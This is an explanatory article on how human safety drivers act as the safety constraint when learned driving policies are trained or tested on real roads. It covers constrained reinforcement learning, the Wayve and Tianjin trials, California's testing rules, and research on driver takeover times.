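# Human safety drivers as the safety constraint in on-road trials of learned driving

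## What is a safety driver, and in what sense is that person a constraint?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches the road and the automation, and takes control when needed. Otherwise, the vehicle drives itself using an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive while engaged.

California makes testing with a safety driver the normal first step. The *Order to Adopt* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires 50,000 miles of automated driving on public roads with a safety driver before a company may apply to test an ordinary car with nobody in the driver's seat. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles. The department finalised these rules on 28 April 2026, according to the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech.

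The safety driver matters most when the vehicle runs a policy, a learned function that maps what the vehicle senses to steering and speed commands. Researchers can write a safety limit into the learning problem itself, but in trials on real roads the limit has usually come from the safety driver, who is a quite different kind of constraint.

### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. At each step the car is in some state (its speed, its position in the lane, the distances to nearby objects), the policy picks an action, the state changes, and a formula gives a number called the reward. A designer might reward forward progress and subtract points for a collision. The program adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further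 in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

Training often proceeds in episodes, each a run from a starting state to some end, such as arrival or a crash. A simulator then puts the car back at the start, but a real car needs someone to drive it back. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) let the safety driver do this. They ended each episode when the safety driver took control and made the reward depend on the distance covered until then.

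If a policy always repeats the best action found so far, the program will never find a better one. So the program also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. A common method is to add random noise to the policy's commands.

Learning by exploring is dangerous on a road because a program may well get into risky situations before it has learned to avoid them, as Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *HAIM-DRL*. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained standard algorithms for a million steps in a driving simulator, with no person supervising, and counted every collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. Soft actor-critic had about 7,900 collisions during training, and proximal policy optimisation had about 45,000.

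### A limit inside the learning problem

The standard way to put safety into the mathematics is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a learning problem that maximises reward while keeping expected cost below a set limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 work by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Alongside the reward r, each state and action now has a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is

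$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, d is the limit, and 𝔼 is the average over all the drives the policy could produce. The policy must collect as much discounted reward as it can while keeping its average discounted cost at or below d.

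One popular way of solving this turns the limit into a penalty. The program trains on r − λc, raising λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d. λ therefore rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. If the cost is collisions and the program trains on a street, the collisions that raise λ are real ones.

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average. Suppose there are 100 equally common routes, the limit d is 0.01 and there is no discounting. Policy A has a 1% chance of a collision on every route. Policy B drives 99 routes perfectly and always crashes on the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 0.01, so both satisfy the constraint, though no sensible test manager would put policy B on the road. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the definition by bounding the expected cost still to come after every history that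 the policy can reach. That would exclude policy B, because its expected remaining cost is 1 once the car has turned onto the bad route. However, the bound is still on an expectation, and it still describes a policy that someone has managed to find.

The other problem is that the constraint describes the solution, which a program still in training does not have yet. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the cost to stay below d under the system's true dynamics, which the learner does not know at the start and has to estimate from data. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims never to visit an unsafe state, but it applies that goal only to the finished policy and assumes that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting that keeps violations contained.

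Some methods do aim for safety along the way. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed an algorithm that keeps every intermediate policy close to the limit, and proved a worst-case bound. After each update the expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε measures how far, in the worst state, the new policy's actions shift the expected cost. This is a real theorem, but the second term can be enormous. With assumed values of γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 it comes to 1.4. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, no policy can have an expected cost above 1, so at those values the bound rules out nothing. Actual violations may be much smaller than the worst case. Even so, according to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), approximation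 errors mean that the algorithm needs extra steps during training to recover from violations, and the recovery does not always work well. The guarantee also needs a first policy that already meets the limit. A driving policy that starts from random numbers does not.

### A limit outside it

The safety driver solves the problem of the untrained policy by brute force. Li and colleagues write the arrangement as one line:

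$$a_{\text{executed}} = I\,a_h + (1-I)\,a_n$$

The policy proposes an action a_n, and the safety driver can override it with an action a_h. The vehicle carries out a_h when the driver intervenes (I = 1) and a_n otherwise (I = 0).

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and the policy proposes 0.3, towards a cyclist. If the person doesn't intervene (I = 0), the car steers 0.3. If the person grabs the wheel and steers −0.2 (I = 1), the car steers −0.2 and the policy's proposal has no effect.

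This formula has no cost c and no limit d, and it does not refer to how the policy computes its proposal. The constraint acts after the policy proposes an action and before that action reaches the wheels, so the learning algorithm can leave the constraint out entirely. In their real-world training, Li and colleagues gave the program no reward and defined no episodes. They used collision cost only in simulation, to measure results.

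The safety of such a trial therefore depends on the policy and the safety driver together. If a policy steered at the same parked van on every trip and the safety driver corrected it every time, the executed actions would never cause a collision, so the pair would satisfy a CMDP with d = 0. The policy alone would hit the van on every trip. Nobody could tell this from the crash record, and the policy need not contain anything that corresponds to "do not hit the van". It might learn something like that rule if the program used the corrections as data, as both Kendall's and Li's groups did in different ways. But those data would record when this particular person stepped in, which is related to a safety limit but is not one.

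(Li and colleagues also write down the mixture of policy and person that the road experiences, in which the person's actions are weighted by the probability G that the person steps in. Their printed formula for G averages the switch over the person's own actions. For the probabilities to add up to one, the average has to run over the policy's proposals, so this is presumably a slip.)

In some ways the human override is a stronger constraint than a CMDP. It works from the first second, when the policy is still random, and the driver judges the current action instead of an average over drives. Huang and colleagues argue that constrained methods only bound the probability of failure and have no explicit mechanism to stop a critical one, whereas a person can act like a driving instructor beside a student. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a student driver, unlike a random policy, can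 already recognise a pedestrian.

The formula's weakness is that it leaves out the driver's reaction time. I becomes 1 in the same step in which the bad proposal appears, and no person is that fast. Li and colleagues' vehicle ran its policy ten times a second. If a safety driver needs one second to notice and act (an assumed figure), the car carries out ten of the policy's actions in that time and, at 50 km/h, travels about 14 metres. The formula also holds only if the person is looking, which is why the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, with a safety driver in the seat, became an important case.

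### The job

California's legal term for a safety driver is "autonomous vehicle test driver". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says this person must monitor what is happening around the vehicle, how the vehicle responds, including its steering and brakes, and how the automated driving system (ADS) reacts to its surroundings and carries out the driving task. The safety driver must also be able to take over the driving immediately. This is more than ordinary driving requires, since an ordinary driver does not have to keep judging how an automated system drives.

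A safety driver must be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer and must have held a licence for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years disqualifies the person. The manufacturer must teach its safety drivers what the system can and cannot do, partly behind the wheel, and have them practise recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, so a new safety driver should not be assigned the least mature software.

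These rules are designed for testing, which the California DMV defines as operation for the purpose of "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the system can do. The DMV requires manufacturers to run trials under controlled conditions first and to reasonably judge that the vehicle is safe to operate on public roads. A policy that starts exploring from random parameters fits that description badly. Kendall's group used a private road, and Li's group used university campus roads.

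Finally, the safety driver must record when and why the automation was switched off, and in learning experiments this record affects the training. In Kendall's experiment, the safety driver could cancel a run that had ended for a reason unrelated to the policy's driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. Otherwise, the program would have learned from the run as if its driving had failed.

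To a bystander, a customer supervising a driver-assistance feature looks much like a safety driver. But California's definition of an automated driving system (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's six-level scale, and features that steer and brake while the owner must supervise throughout are Level 2. The customer has bought a product and is using it to get somewhere, not to run an experiment, and the manufacturer does not have to vet the customer's driving record or provide behind-the-wheel training. Findings about customers may well apply to safety drivers, but that needs to be argued.

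Unlike a safety driver, an engineer who rides along to log data has a screen to look at, usually no pedals, and no duty to watch the road. When a company gives both jobs to one person, every glance at the screen takes time away from watching the road.

### Four words for one moment

A takeover is the act of assuming control from the automation, as when a test car drifts towards a parked van and the safety driver turns the wheel. In Li and colleagues' vehicle, the driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

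If the learning program stores the moment of a takeover and trains on it, the takeover is also an intervention. Much of the literature uses "intervention" for any takeover, but the distinction is useful because many takeovers are never used for training.

A disengagement is a log entry recording that the automation switched off during a drive. The system may switch itself off after a fault, or a safety driver may switch it off before a lunch break, so a disengagement does not always involve an emergency or a human decision. Legal definitions have been narrower. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in force until the 2026 rules replaced it, counted only deactivations after a detected failure or when safety required the driver to take over. But when the California DMV explained why it dropped the requirement, it described the requirement as covering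 any deactivation, including routine ones. Companies could have read the rule either way.

The remaining term, safety filter, refers to a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it when it would lead to an unsafe state. Kushwaha and colleagues give a driving example in which the filter enforces a minimum distance to other objects at every step. They note that algorithms often use an external mechanism to enforce limits that apply at every step, because a policy struggles to learn never to break them. The formula for a safety filter is the same as the one for the human override, except that a computed rule replaces the person's judgement and a known safe action replaces a_h. The safety driver therefore takes the place of a safety filter, but to do the filter's work, the driver would have to catch every unsafe proposal while a safe alternative still exists.

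## How have on-road learning experiments used the safety driver?

Few research groups have published trials in which a policy kept changing while it drove a real vehicle. The best described trial is by Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a self-driving company then based in Cambridge, England.

### Eleven episodes on a private road

Their car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle, with a single camera on the roof. The team converted it to drive-by-wire, fitting motors to the steering and brake and imitating the throttle signal electronically so that an onboard computer could drive. The policy, which started from random parameters, took in the camera image, speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed.

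The car started at one end of a 250-metre private road, and the policy drove until the car had left its lane and could not recover. The safety driver then took over. The driver could release the drive-by-wire system by using the steering wheel, brake or throttle, switching off the automation, or pressing the emergency stop, and the software treated the release as the end of the episode. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, whether or not the driver noticed.

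The safety driver then took about ten seconds to put the car back in the middle of the road, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, which adds up to the distance driven before the takeover if nothing is discounted. But the team used a discount factor of 0.9. If the car drove on for ever at a steady speed v, the discounted total would be

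$$v+0.9v+0.81v+\dots=\frac{v}{1-0.9}=10v$$

A takeover stops the reward, so the policy loses at most about ten steps' worth of it. The loss is the same whether the safety driver was keeping a wheel off the grass or keeping the car from hitting a tree. The experiment had no separate safety penalty and no limit on one, so the policy learned to postpone takeovers rather than to satisfy a constraint.

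Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. Taking over early is also safer. On the road, though, their safety driver was less conservative and let the car reach a position it could not recover from. A driver can wait that long only if the car is slow and the road is almost empty.

The safety driver also affected how boldly the program could explore. The noise x that the program added to the policy's commands evolved like this:

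$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta(\mu-x_t)+\sigma\epsilon_t$$

Here ε is a fresh random number, σ sets the size of the random changes, μ is the value the noise drifts back towards, and θ sets how strongly it is pulled back. In the simulator, the team used θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. Assuming μ is 0, noise of 0.5 falls to 0.2 at the next step and 0.08 at the one after, ignoring new random changes. Kendall and colleagues described a direct trade-off in which a strong pull and small random changes make the noise easier for the safety driver to anticipate, but larger changes try out more of the possible actions.

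These are their results on the 250-metre road, with the best performance of each policy:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement in the test | Disengagements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
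| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no disengagement | 0 |

The last policy took a short code for each image as input. A second network, an autoencoder, learned to produce that code during the experiment, starting with five episodes of purely random driving.

The first two distances per disengagement are 250 metres divided by the number of disengagements. The third is not, and is presumably how far the car got before its single disengagement. A run with no disengagements over 250 metres of the road the policy trained on is very weak evidence of safety.

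The most successful policy drove only 195.5 metres during training, which is less than one length of the road and about 18 metres per episode. At an assumed average of 5 km/h, the driving would take 2 minutes and 20 seconds of the 15 minutes, so the safety driver supervised the learning policy for a few minutes at most.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that the reward had limits. A policy might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, because they lead to takeovers. And as the policy improves, takeovers become rarer, leaving less to learn from.

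### Other vehicles, other supervisors

A car had learned on the road before Wayve's trial. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, trained a neural network to steer using only data from the real car. Kendall and colleagues describe the task as following a GPS path in a place without obstacles, with a reward based on how far the car strayed from the path. According to *data efficient rl*, a web page on Riedmiller's research, the work dates from 2006, involved colleagues at Stanford and needed less than 20 minutes of real driving.

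The driving time was short because the method, neural fitted Q iteration, uses data efficiently. The program stores every transition (the state, the action and the next state) and repeatedly refits the network to all of them at once, instead of learning from each one only as it happens. Riedmiller's *Neural Reinforcement Learning for Control* reports that, on the standard test problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method found its first successful policy after 197 episodes on average, or just under five minutes of interaction, compared with more than 100,000 episodes for an earlier method that learned as it went. In a car, fewer episodes also mean fewer chances for a safety driver to miss something.

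Riedmiller's slides also give a general method for handling hard limits, such as not damaging the robot. If the robot breaks the limit, the run ends with a penalty larger than the total for any successful run. In his example, each step carries a penalty of 1 and a failure carries a penalty of 1,000. This is much harsher than Wayve's rule, under which a takeover only stopped the reward. As with λ in a CMDP, though, the program learns only after a failure has happened or someone has stepped in to stop one.

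In imitation learning, a program learns to copy a person instead of maximising a reward. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts DAgger, a method in which the learning policy does part of the driving while the expert keeps indicating the right action. Kelly and colleagues argue that DAgger is less safe because the expert is not fully in control. It probably also gives worse examples, because the car seems to lag behind the expert's commands. HG-DAgger lets the expert take full control, and was tested on a real driving task as well as in simulation. It also learns a threshold for how uncertain the policy may be before its driving becomes suspect. This threshold is the nearest thing to a learned safety limit in these trials, but it predicts where the finished policy will do badly and does not bound a cost.

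*Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning Without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2018) trained a policy to steer in the racing game Assetto Corsa, not on a road. "Without a simulator" meant that the program saw only the screen, with no access to the game's internal data, and had to learn in real time. The 2016 version, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, is still relevant for its safety arrangement. Before exploration began, a person's labels were used to train a network that sorted game images into safe and unsafe. Whenever the network classified the current image as unsafe, a separate, previously trained policy took control until the danger had passed. Hilleli and El-Yaniv reported far fewer accidents, mostly early in training, but not zero, which is acceptable in a game.

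Some groups have replaced the safety driver with software on a physical vehicle too. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), an automatic supervisor oversaw a policy that started from random parameters and learned during two laps, or about 800 steps, at a constant 2 m/s. The trained policy steered more smoothly than one trained in a simulator and then moved to the vehicle.

The Tianjin University group that had trained a policy under a human driver in 2025 used a computed safety filter in place of the driver a year later. In *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy first learned to copy 24 human drives past obstacles, 12 on each side, then continued learning on the vehicle under the filter. The filter used a model of the vehicle to predict where each action the policy proposed would lead. It checked a number h, which is zero or more when the vehicle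 is safe and can be thought of as the clearance to an obstacle beyond a required margin. At each predicted step, h must be at least a fixed fraction ρ of its previous value. With ρ = 0.9 (assumed), a vehicle with 1 metre to spare must still have at least 0.9 metres one step later.

The prediction is only as good as the model. If reality can fall short of the condition by up to ε at each step, the guarantee becomes

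$$h_t\ge\rho^t h_0-\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 2 cm (both assumed), the vehicle could eventually be 20 cm inside its margin. The guarantee also applies only when the filter runs, and only while the filter can still find a proposal that passes.

The researchers wrote this limit by hand rather than having the policy learn it, but the policy did learn to make proposals that the filter corrected less often. On a course where the researchers had blocked one of the two demonstrated routes, the filter corrected 0.68% of the policy's proposals, compared with 4.31% for a policy trained only to copy the human drives.

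*ReBound* (2026) did not need to prevent crashes during training. On a laboratory track, a reset policy recovered the vehicle after a collision and driving continued. The policy replaces Wayve's safety driver in the ten-second job of putting the car back, but not in the more important job of preventing crashes. On a second circuit, the trained vehicle averaged 1.9 m/s and covered 20.5 metres per episode, with a standard deviation as large as the average.

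The trials with physical vehicles compare as follows. Dashes mark details that remain unclear.

| Trial | Vehicle and place | Supervisor | Speed | End of an episode | Where the safety limit was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedmiller and colleagues, 2007 | Car on a site without obstacles | – | – | – | – |
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Two-seat car on a 250 m private road | Safety driver | Up to 10 km/h | Takeover, or speed above 10 km/h | With the safety driver, plus the speed rule |
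| Kelly and colleagues, 2018 | Real-world driving task | Human expert | – | – | With the expert, plus a learned uncertainty threshold |
| *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, 2022 | Physical vehicle, two laps | Software | 7.2 km/h | – | In the supervising software |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Ground vehicle on campus roads with pedestrians, bicycles and cars | Human driver with a switch, wheel and pedals | – | No episodes; 100,000 steps in all | With the driver |
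| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Ground vehicle on obstacle courses | Computed safety filter | – | – | In the filter, written by hand |
| *ReBound*, 2026 | Vehicle on laboratory tracks | Reset policy, after collisions | About 7 km/h on the second track | Driving continued after collisions | None that had to prevent collisions |

### Updating a policy and testing one

In most public-road trials of learned driving, the policy does not change during the drive, so these trials belong in a different table. Engineers train the policy elsewhere, freeze its parameters, and then test it in the car.

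Wayve's next public milestone was a trial of this kind. *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes how the company trained a policy to copy 30 hours of human driving, then tested it over 35 km on two urban routes that were not in the training data. In separate tests, another car drove in front and forced the policy to stop. The traffic and junctions of central Cambridge made this much harder driving than the private road, but the policy was not exploring, and Wayve added no noise to its steering.

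Kendall's 2018 software already let the safety driver choose between a "train" task, which added noise and updated the policy, and a "test" task, which ran the policy unchanged.

A safety driver supervising a frozen policy can learn its habits, such as braking late for parked vans. When the policy is updated every half minute, what the driver learned in one episode may be wrong in the next, and exploration noise makes even an unchanged policy less predictable. A needless takeover while testing a frozen policy spoils one log entry, but during learning it can change the policy unless the driver cancels the episode.

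<br>

Whether the policy is frozen also affects how to interpret the results. Thirty-five kilometres driven with a frozen policy provide evidence about that one policy. Wayve could therefore train versions on less data, compare how often people had to intervene, and find a strong correlation between the intervention rate and the amount of training data. In the 2018 training runs, each episode tested a slightly different policy, so the total number of takeovers would not describe any single policy.

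A company can learn from the road without exploring on it by recording takeovers while it tests a frozen policy, training a new version in a data centre, and then sending out that version, also frozen. Unlike exploration from random parameters, this cycle fits well with California's definition of testing. In 2019 Wayve listed takeovers and the driver's corrections among its possible learning signals, although the policy it tested that year had learned only from human driving.

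### How much of the safety came from the person?

No group in the table ran the same trial with and without its human supervisor, but Wayve's numbers allow a rough estimate of the difference.

At first, the policy's random actions led to a takeover every 7.35 metres. If the safety driver missed one necessary takeover in a hundred (an assumed figure, and a good performance), the random policy would make an uncorrected error about every 735 metres. On a private road at 10 km/h, that probably means a small car rolling off the edge of the lane. At 50 km/h the same car has 25 times the kinetic energy, and on a public street there could be a cyclist next to it. The safety driver kept the number of failures down, the low speed and empty road limited the harm from each one, and the short training runs left few chances to fail. At higher speed or on a public street, a driver who misses one takeover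 in a hundred is nowhere near good enough for a random policy.

The 2026 trial in Tianjin illustrates how many failures researchers can accept on a closed course. In the final test, a corner with two obstacles, the researchers froze the policies and switched the filter off. The policy that had only copied human drives completed 11 of its 20 runs safely, and the policy that had gone on learning completed 19. A conventional controller with the safety condition built in completed 17, and in one recorded run it hit the second obstacle. On a city street, the first policy's nine failures would have ended the trial long before the 20th run.

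For the person's own contribution, the only direct comparison comes from a simulator. When Li and colleagues trained a policy there with a person at a racing wheel, it had about 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, or 0.6 per thousand. Their unsupervised soft actor-critic runs had about 8 per thousand. The two programs also learned in different ways, so the person may not deserve all of the credit. Still, a person driving the whole 50,000 steps had 23 collisions, so the supervised policy was not much worse than its supervisor. (People may also take more risks in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody.)

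The human driver probably mattered most in their campus trial, since the road had pedestrians, bicycles and cars and the policy started out random. They reported how the takeover rate changed as the policy learned, but that rate does not show whether the driver took over with five metres to spare or half a metre.

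## How quickly can a person take over?

How close a car gets to a parked van before the safety driver regains control depends on how long the takeover lasts and how much time the fault leaves before a collision.

### From fault to steering input

Suppose a policy fails to move out for the van. The safety driver has to notice this, understand it (is the car late, or is it not going to move out at all?), decide whether to brake or steer, and move a hand or a foot. Then the car has to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe almost the same sequence, ending when the driver brakes or steers. (A supervisor outside the car would also have to wait for the network.)

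The car's own braking delay is short but matters at speed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) models it as a lag of 0.3 seconds, so 0.3 seconds after a sudden brake command the car has reached about 63% of the deceleration the driver asked for. At 45 mph (72 km/h), this lag adds nearly 6 metres to the stopping distance.

The standard measure, takeover time, covers only part of the sequence, from a takeover request (an alert asking the person to take control) to the person's first deliberate control input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers generally count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Some teams instead end the measurement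 when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button, so two studies can report different takeover times for identical behaviour.

Measuring takeover time from a request makes sense for Level 3 cars, whose customers may read or watch a film until the car alerts them. A safety driver usually gets no request. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, the same mistake keeps it from sounding an alarm, so the driver has to notice the fault by watching. The driver can't see the fault at first, because a car that is about to hit a parked van behaves just like one that is about to brake for it.

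### Takeover times in experiments

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car. Some studies measured from a critical event on the road instead of from a takeover request, so their times include how long the driver took to notice the event.

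To find out what makes people faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the collision or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
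| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request, compared with getting none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

People take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can take over from how fast they are motivated to. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people take when they have plenty of time. In urgent situations, with at most 8 seconds to a collision or an instruction to react as fast as possible, the mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds.

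None of these averages describes a safety driver directly, but Zhang and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 520 of them, with a separate term for each condition. For a person who is supervising a Level 2 system, has empty hands and no other task, gets no alert and faces an urgent situation, most terms are zero and the formula shrinks to

$$\ln T = 1.062 - 0.466 + 0.182\,R$$

where T is the average takeover time in seconds and R is 1 if the driver has to take other road users into account and 0 otherwise. This gives 1.8 seconds on an empty road and 2.2 seconds with other road users. The estimate is rough, since only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request.

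(Anyone comparing raw averages across the studies would conclude that requests slow people down. The mean is 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 with one. But the experiments without requests were mostly about Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed to be watching already. Within a single study, a request makes people faster.)

An average can also hide the slow takeovers that lead to crashes. Suppose one driver's takeover times average 1.8 seconds. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds and a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, half of this driver's takeovers would begin within 1.6 seconds, but one in a hundred would begin after more than 4.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how likely a crash is. The experiments also tended to leave out participants who never reacted.

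### Takeover times on real roads

Test drivers appear to be much faster than people in simulators. Early versions of California's annual disengagement report required manufacturers to state how long the driver took to take manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Dixit, Chand and Nair analysed the reports in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) and found an average of 0.83 seconds. In their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite a later collection of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

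These figures probably understate how long drivers take to react. The companies timed their own drivers, and each reported in its own format. When a driver takes over unprompted, there is no alert to time from, so the reported time may well leave out the moments before the driver noticed anything, and a fault the driver missed altogether has no reaction time to report.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a BMW experiment by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, timed drivers' whole response to a steering error, including the time they took to notice it. Twenty people drove with their hands off the wheel on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat, who had a second set of pedals, secretly triggered the error, which made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. Each participant experienced this twice, once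 with an urgent warning and once without.

In video recordings, 18 participants put their hands on the wheel and began to steer between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the car started to move sideways. They reacted faster with a warning than without one. The drift with the warning always came first, and people are usually faster the second time, so the warning may have helped more than the comparison suggests. People who regularly used such systems were no faster than people who had never used one.

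All the participants controlled both drifts, although several put a wheel over the lane line. But the BMW team triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and the road nearby was clear, so the times are those of alert people facing a simple problem.

### Why a fast first input is not a good takeover

The danger often grows for a while after the driver's first input starts the recovery. Wang and Zhou studied this in recordings from 364 ordinary drivers using driver-assistance systems. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, leaving 6,206 takeovers during normal lane keeping or car following.

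Wang and Zhou timed the driver's first action against the logged disengagement, because these drivers had received no request to take over and the recordings cannot show when a driver first noticed a problem. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had already begun to act when the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

Another analysis covered 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of them, time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

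The reason is partly mechanical. If s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision (TTC) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt}=-1+\frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time-to-collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the time-to-collision still falls by 0.6 seconds every second. It stops falling only if the car brakes at 1.25 m/s² or more. A driver can therefore take over quickly but brake too gently to stop the time-to-collision from falling.

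A driver can also take over too roughly. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous braking or steering when people had little time or a heavy mental load. In BMW's experiment, some participants reacted so strongly that the safety driver stepped in to steady the car.

A quick response may also come before the driver has understood the whole scene. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues) describes a Waymo prototype at a junction in Mountain View, California. The software decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop the car, so the test driver took over as a precaution. The car in front was also yielding, and a vehicle behind was changing lanes. The driver could do little except brake, and the vehicle behind hit the prototype, although the takeover would look good if judged only by reaction time.

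Researchers measure takeover quality as well as speed. Common measures are the lowest time-to-collision, the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and how far the car strays from the lane centre. Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators in their review and found no agreed standard. Relying on a single indicator can be misleading because, for example, braking hard raises the lowest time-to-collision, which looks safer, but is unpleasant for the people inside and dangerous if someone is following closely.

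In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers recorded the response time and drift from the lane centre of 40 people during simulated disengagements. Favaro, Seewald and colleagues, in *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles*, found that the maximum drift rose by more than 116% at higher speed settings. The older participants did as well as the younger ones or better.

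The time budget for a takeover is the time between the request and the collision or system limit. In the experiments in the 2026 review, the recommended budgets for a good takeover are 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these budgets left drivers 6 seconds after their first input, more than twice the 2.65 seconds they took to make it.

The same researchers then ran their own simulator experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). They had 57 people travel on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h and asked them to take over 7 seconds before they would reach a crash blocking their lane. In the safest and most comfortable takeovers, drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. However, everyone was given the same 7 seconds, so those drivers had reacted within 1 or 2 seconds. The result may show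 that extra time helps, or that people who react quickly are good drivers.

A car that issues takeover requests can be designed around these numbers. Mercedes-Benz gives its customers 10 seconds to respond. When a safety driver is watching a faulty policy, the time available depends on the road situation and may be far shorter.

### Do simulator results apply to trained test drivers?

Measured takeover times could be too long or too short for safety drivers. A safety driver should be faster than the average participant, because the job is to watch the road, there is no phone or film to put down, and the driver may know how the software tends to behave. Zhang and colleagues add that people in a simulator may feel little danger and so have less reason to hurry.

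However, people in experiments know that something will happen. In the 57-person experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each person did this nine times. BMW's participants had two steering errors in less than an hour of driving. A safety driver may go for hours without a serious fault, and attention tends to fade during long, uneventful monitoring. Most experiments also give participants an alarm, which a safety driver rarely gets.

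Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real roads than its exact size. It is reasonable to believe that a test driver holding a phone takes over more slowly, but not that the delay is exactly 1.33 seconds.

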